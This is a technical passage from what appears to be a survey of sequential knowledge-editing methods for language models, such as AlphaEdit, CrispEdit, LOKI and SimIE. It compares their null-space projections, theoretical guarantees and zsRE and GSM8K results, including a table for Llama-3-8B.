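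CrispEdit had the highest efficacy after an instruction and left general abilities almost unchanged. It made the 3,000 edits in about four minutes, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours. The ability scores use only 200 examples per task, so the 2.5-point gain on GSM8K is within sampling error.

On bare questions, AlphaEdit beat CrispEdit by 12 points on CounterFact and 45 points on WikiBigEdit, although it harmed the model's mathematical ability more on both. LocFT-BF scored 69.5% in this comparison but 99.0% in its own paper, where the training answers ended with an end-of-text marker, so the different set-up probably explains part of its deficit. The main tests don't measure locality, so they don't show how many related facts changed.

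Adam-NSCL's result is hard to explain by the size of its null space alone. A null space that is too small should weaken edits while leaving other abilities intact, but Adam-NSCL lost 34 points on GSM8K. Ikram and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit needs such a loose cutoff to make room for edits that its null space no longer protects old abilities. This could also apply to Adam-NSCL.

Without the projection, the same training harmed the model's abilities, but a projection based on as few as 100 ordinary texts was enough to preserve them. A hundred texts can't represent everything the model knows, but they may be enough to find the directions that most text shares. If so, the projection would protect general skills better than rare facts.

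### The weights' own null space

*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) takes the allowed directions from the weights, so it does not need ordinary text. These directions form the null space of W, the set of all vectors x for which Wx = 0. In Llama-3-8B, W maps vectors with 14,336 entries to vectors with 4,096, so this space has at least 10,240 dimensions. LOKI trains on the new fact by gradient descent and projects the gradients so that every row of Δ lies in this space.

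Their theorem is that Wx = 0 if W started at zero and x is orthogonal to every key that W received during training. As in fine-tuning, each training step adds multiples of outer products gkᵀ to W, where k is a key. W is therefore a sum of such terms, and each term gives zero when multiplied by x because kᵀx = 0.

The theorem assumes plain gradient steps and initial weights close to zero. To apply it to the finished model's keys, Eskandar and colleagues also assume that these are nearly the same as the keys during training. They call this a strong assumption and support it with research on networks whose weights barely change during training.

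Even if all the premises hold, the theorem shows only that LOKI's space contains every safe direction. To guarantee protection, it would also have to show that the space contains no unsafe ones. Suppose a matrix with a single row starts at zero and is trained to return 1 for the key (1,1) and 0 for the key (0,1). Training converges to W = (1,0), whose null space consists of the multiples of (0,1). LOKI would allow the change Δ = (0,1), which raises the values of both training keys by 1. In real models, the preserved keys usually leave no exact null space, which makes the theorem's conclusion trivial.

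LOKI does have a different exact guarantee: any key that is a weighted sum of W's rows keeps its value. These rows span at most 4,096 dimensions, so most real keys are probably partly outside that span. Eskandar and colleagues measured the distance between the weights' null space and AlphaEdit's approximate null space, which would be zero if the two were identical. Across five layers of Llama-3-8B, the distance was 2.4 to 3.2, compared with 3.7 to 5.0 for random spaces of the same dimension. The two spaces therefore overlap more than they would by chance, but they are far from identical.

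The projection still worked well in tests. After 1,000 successive zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, adding it raised locality from 41% to 87% and efficacy from 82% to 91%. LOKI used only 1,000 of the 10,240 directions and didn't rank them by safety. The experiment didn't test a random space of the same size, so the benefit may come partly from restricting edits to fewer directions. zsRE is also an easy test of locality.

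LOKI's rule for choosing which layers to edit also carries over to AlphaEdit. For each fact, LOKI uses a statistical measure of dependence to choose the layers whose internal vectors depend most on the model's output and least on its input. With this rule, AlphaEdit's locality after 1,000 edits rose from 65% to 78%. LOKI does not need AlphaEdit's preparation, which would take about 25 hours for all 32 layers on an H200 graphics card.

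### Remembering earlier edits

LOKI recomputes the null space before each edit, but nothing in its condition makes a new edit avoid the keys of earlier ones. An editor can add this protection by putting those keys into M. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* does so for gradient steps. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) replaces the ordinary step −ηY, where Y is the gradient, with

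Δ = −ηY(I + S)⁻¹,

where S is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over earlier edits. This is the unique minimum of ‖Δ + ηY‖² + Σ‖Δkᵢ‖², so it balances staying close to the ordinary step against changing the earlier edits' values. For example, let the earlier key be (1,1) and the new one (1,0). An ordinary step changes both values equally. With the protecting matrix, the earlier value changes half as much as the new one. The editor stores only a matrix of fixed size, but the proof concerns one step at a time, not the result of the whole sequence.

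The sequential version of CrispEdit stores its curvature statistics in a similar way. After every 100 edits, it adds statistics from the new facts to a running average, so later edits avoid directions that matter for earlier ones. This protection has the same second-order limits as the original.

*Towards Lifelong Model Editing via Simulating Ideal Editor* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents SimIE, a framework that adds a correction to an existing editor without changing the editor itself. The correction is meant to reproduce the weight change Δ that an ideal editor would make if it received all the edits at once. For one matrix, let K contain the keys of all edits so far and R the wanted changes in their values. If ΔK = R has an exact solution, the smallest one is RK⁺, where K⁺ is the Moore-Penrose inverse of K, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix.

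K⁺ is the limit of Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹ as λ goes to zero. SimIE keeps λ above zero so that it can update the solution one edit at a time. The batch-equivalent method also works towards a joint solution, but its objective includes the preserved keys. The smallest weight change isn't generally the least damaging one, so ROME's optimality theorem no longer applies when ROME is wrapped in SimIE.

SimIE's theory relies on two assumptions that Guo and colleagues call mild. They prove that if only one assumption fails, the solution remains either near-optimal in a statistical sense or stable against the disturbances that sequential editing introduces. If both fail, improving one of these properties worsens the other.

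Choosing λ involves such a trade-off. In the earlier example with the keys (1,1) and (1,1.1), whose values should change by 2 and 0, the exact solution has the second row (22,−20). If an error in the already edited model shifts the second target from 0 to 0.1, the row becomes (21,−19), so each entry changes by ten times as much as the target. With λ = 1, the same error changes the entries by only about 0.02, but the edit changes both values by about 0.8 instead of by 2 and 0.

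Guo and colleagues report that standard editors with SimIE perform about as well as methods designed for long sequences. Eskandar and colleagues separately tested SimIE applied to ROME, with λ = 10. The table gives their zsRE results on Llama-3-8B in percent.

| Method | Efficacy, 1 edit | Locality, 1 edit | Efficacy, 1,000 edits | Locality, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99 | 96 | 3 | 2 |
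| ROME with SimIE | 75 | 79 | 69 | 75 |
| AlphaEdit | 99 | 99 | 76 | 65 |
| LOKI | 100 | 99 | 91 | 88 |

SimIE prevented ROME's collapse, but ROME wrapped in SimIE failed on a quarter of single edits, whereas ROME alone almost always succeeded. A λ of 10 would have this effect if the keys are short, because the wrapped editor would then make only a fraction of the wanted change. The pattern was similar on Mistral-7B, where SimIE lowered ROME's efficacy on single edits from 79% to 62%, but efficacy after 1,000 edits was 59%, compared with 4% for ROME alone.
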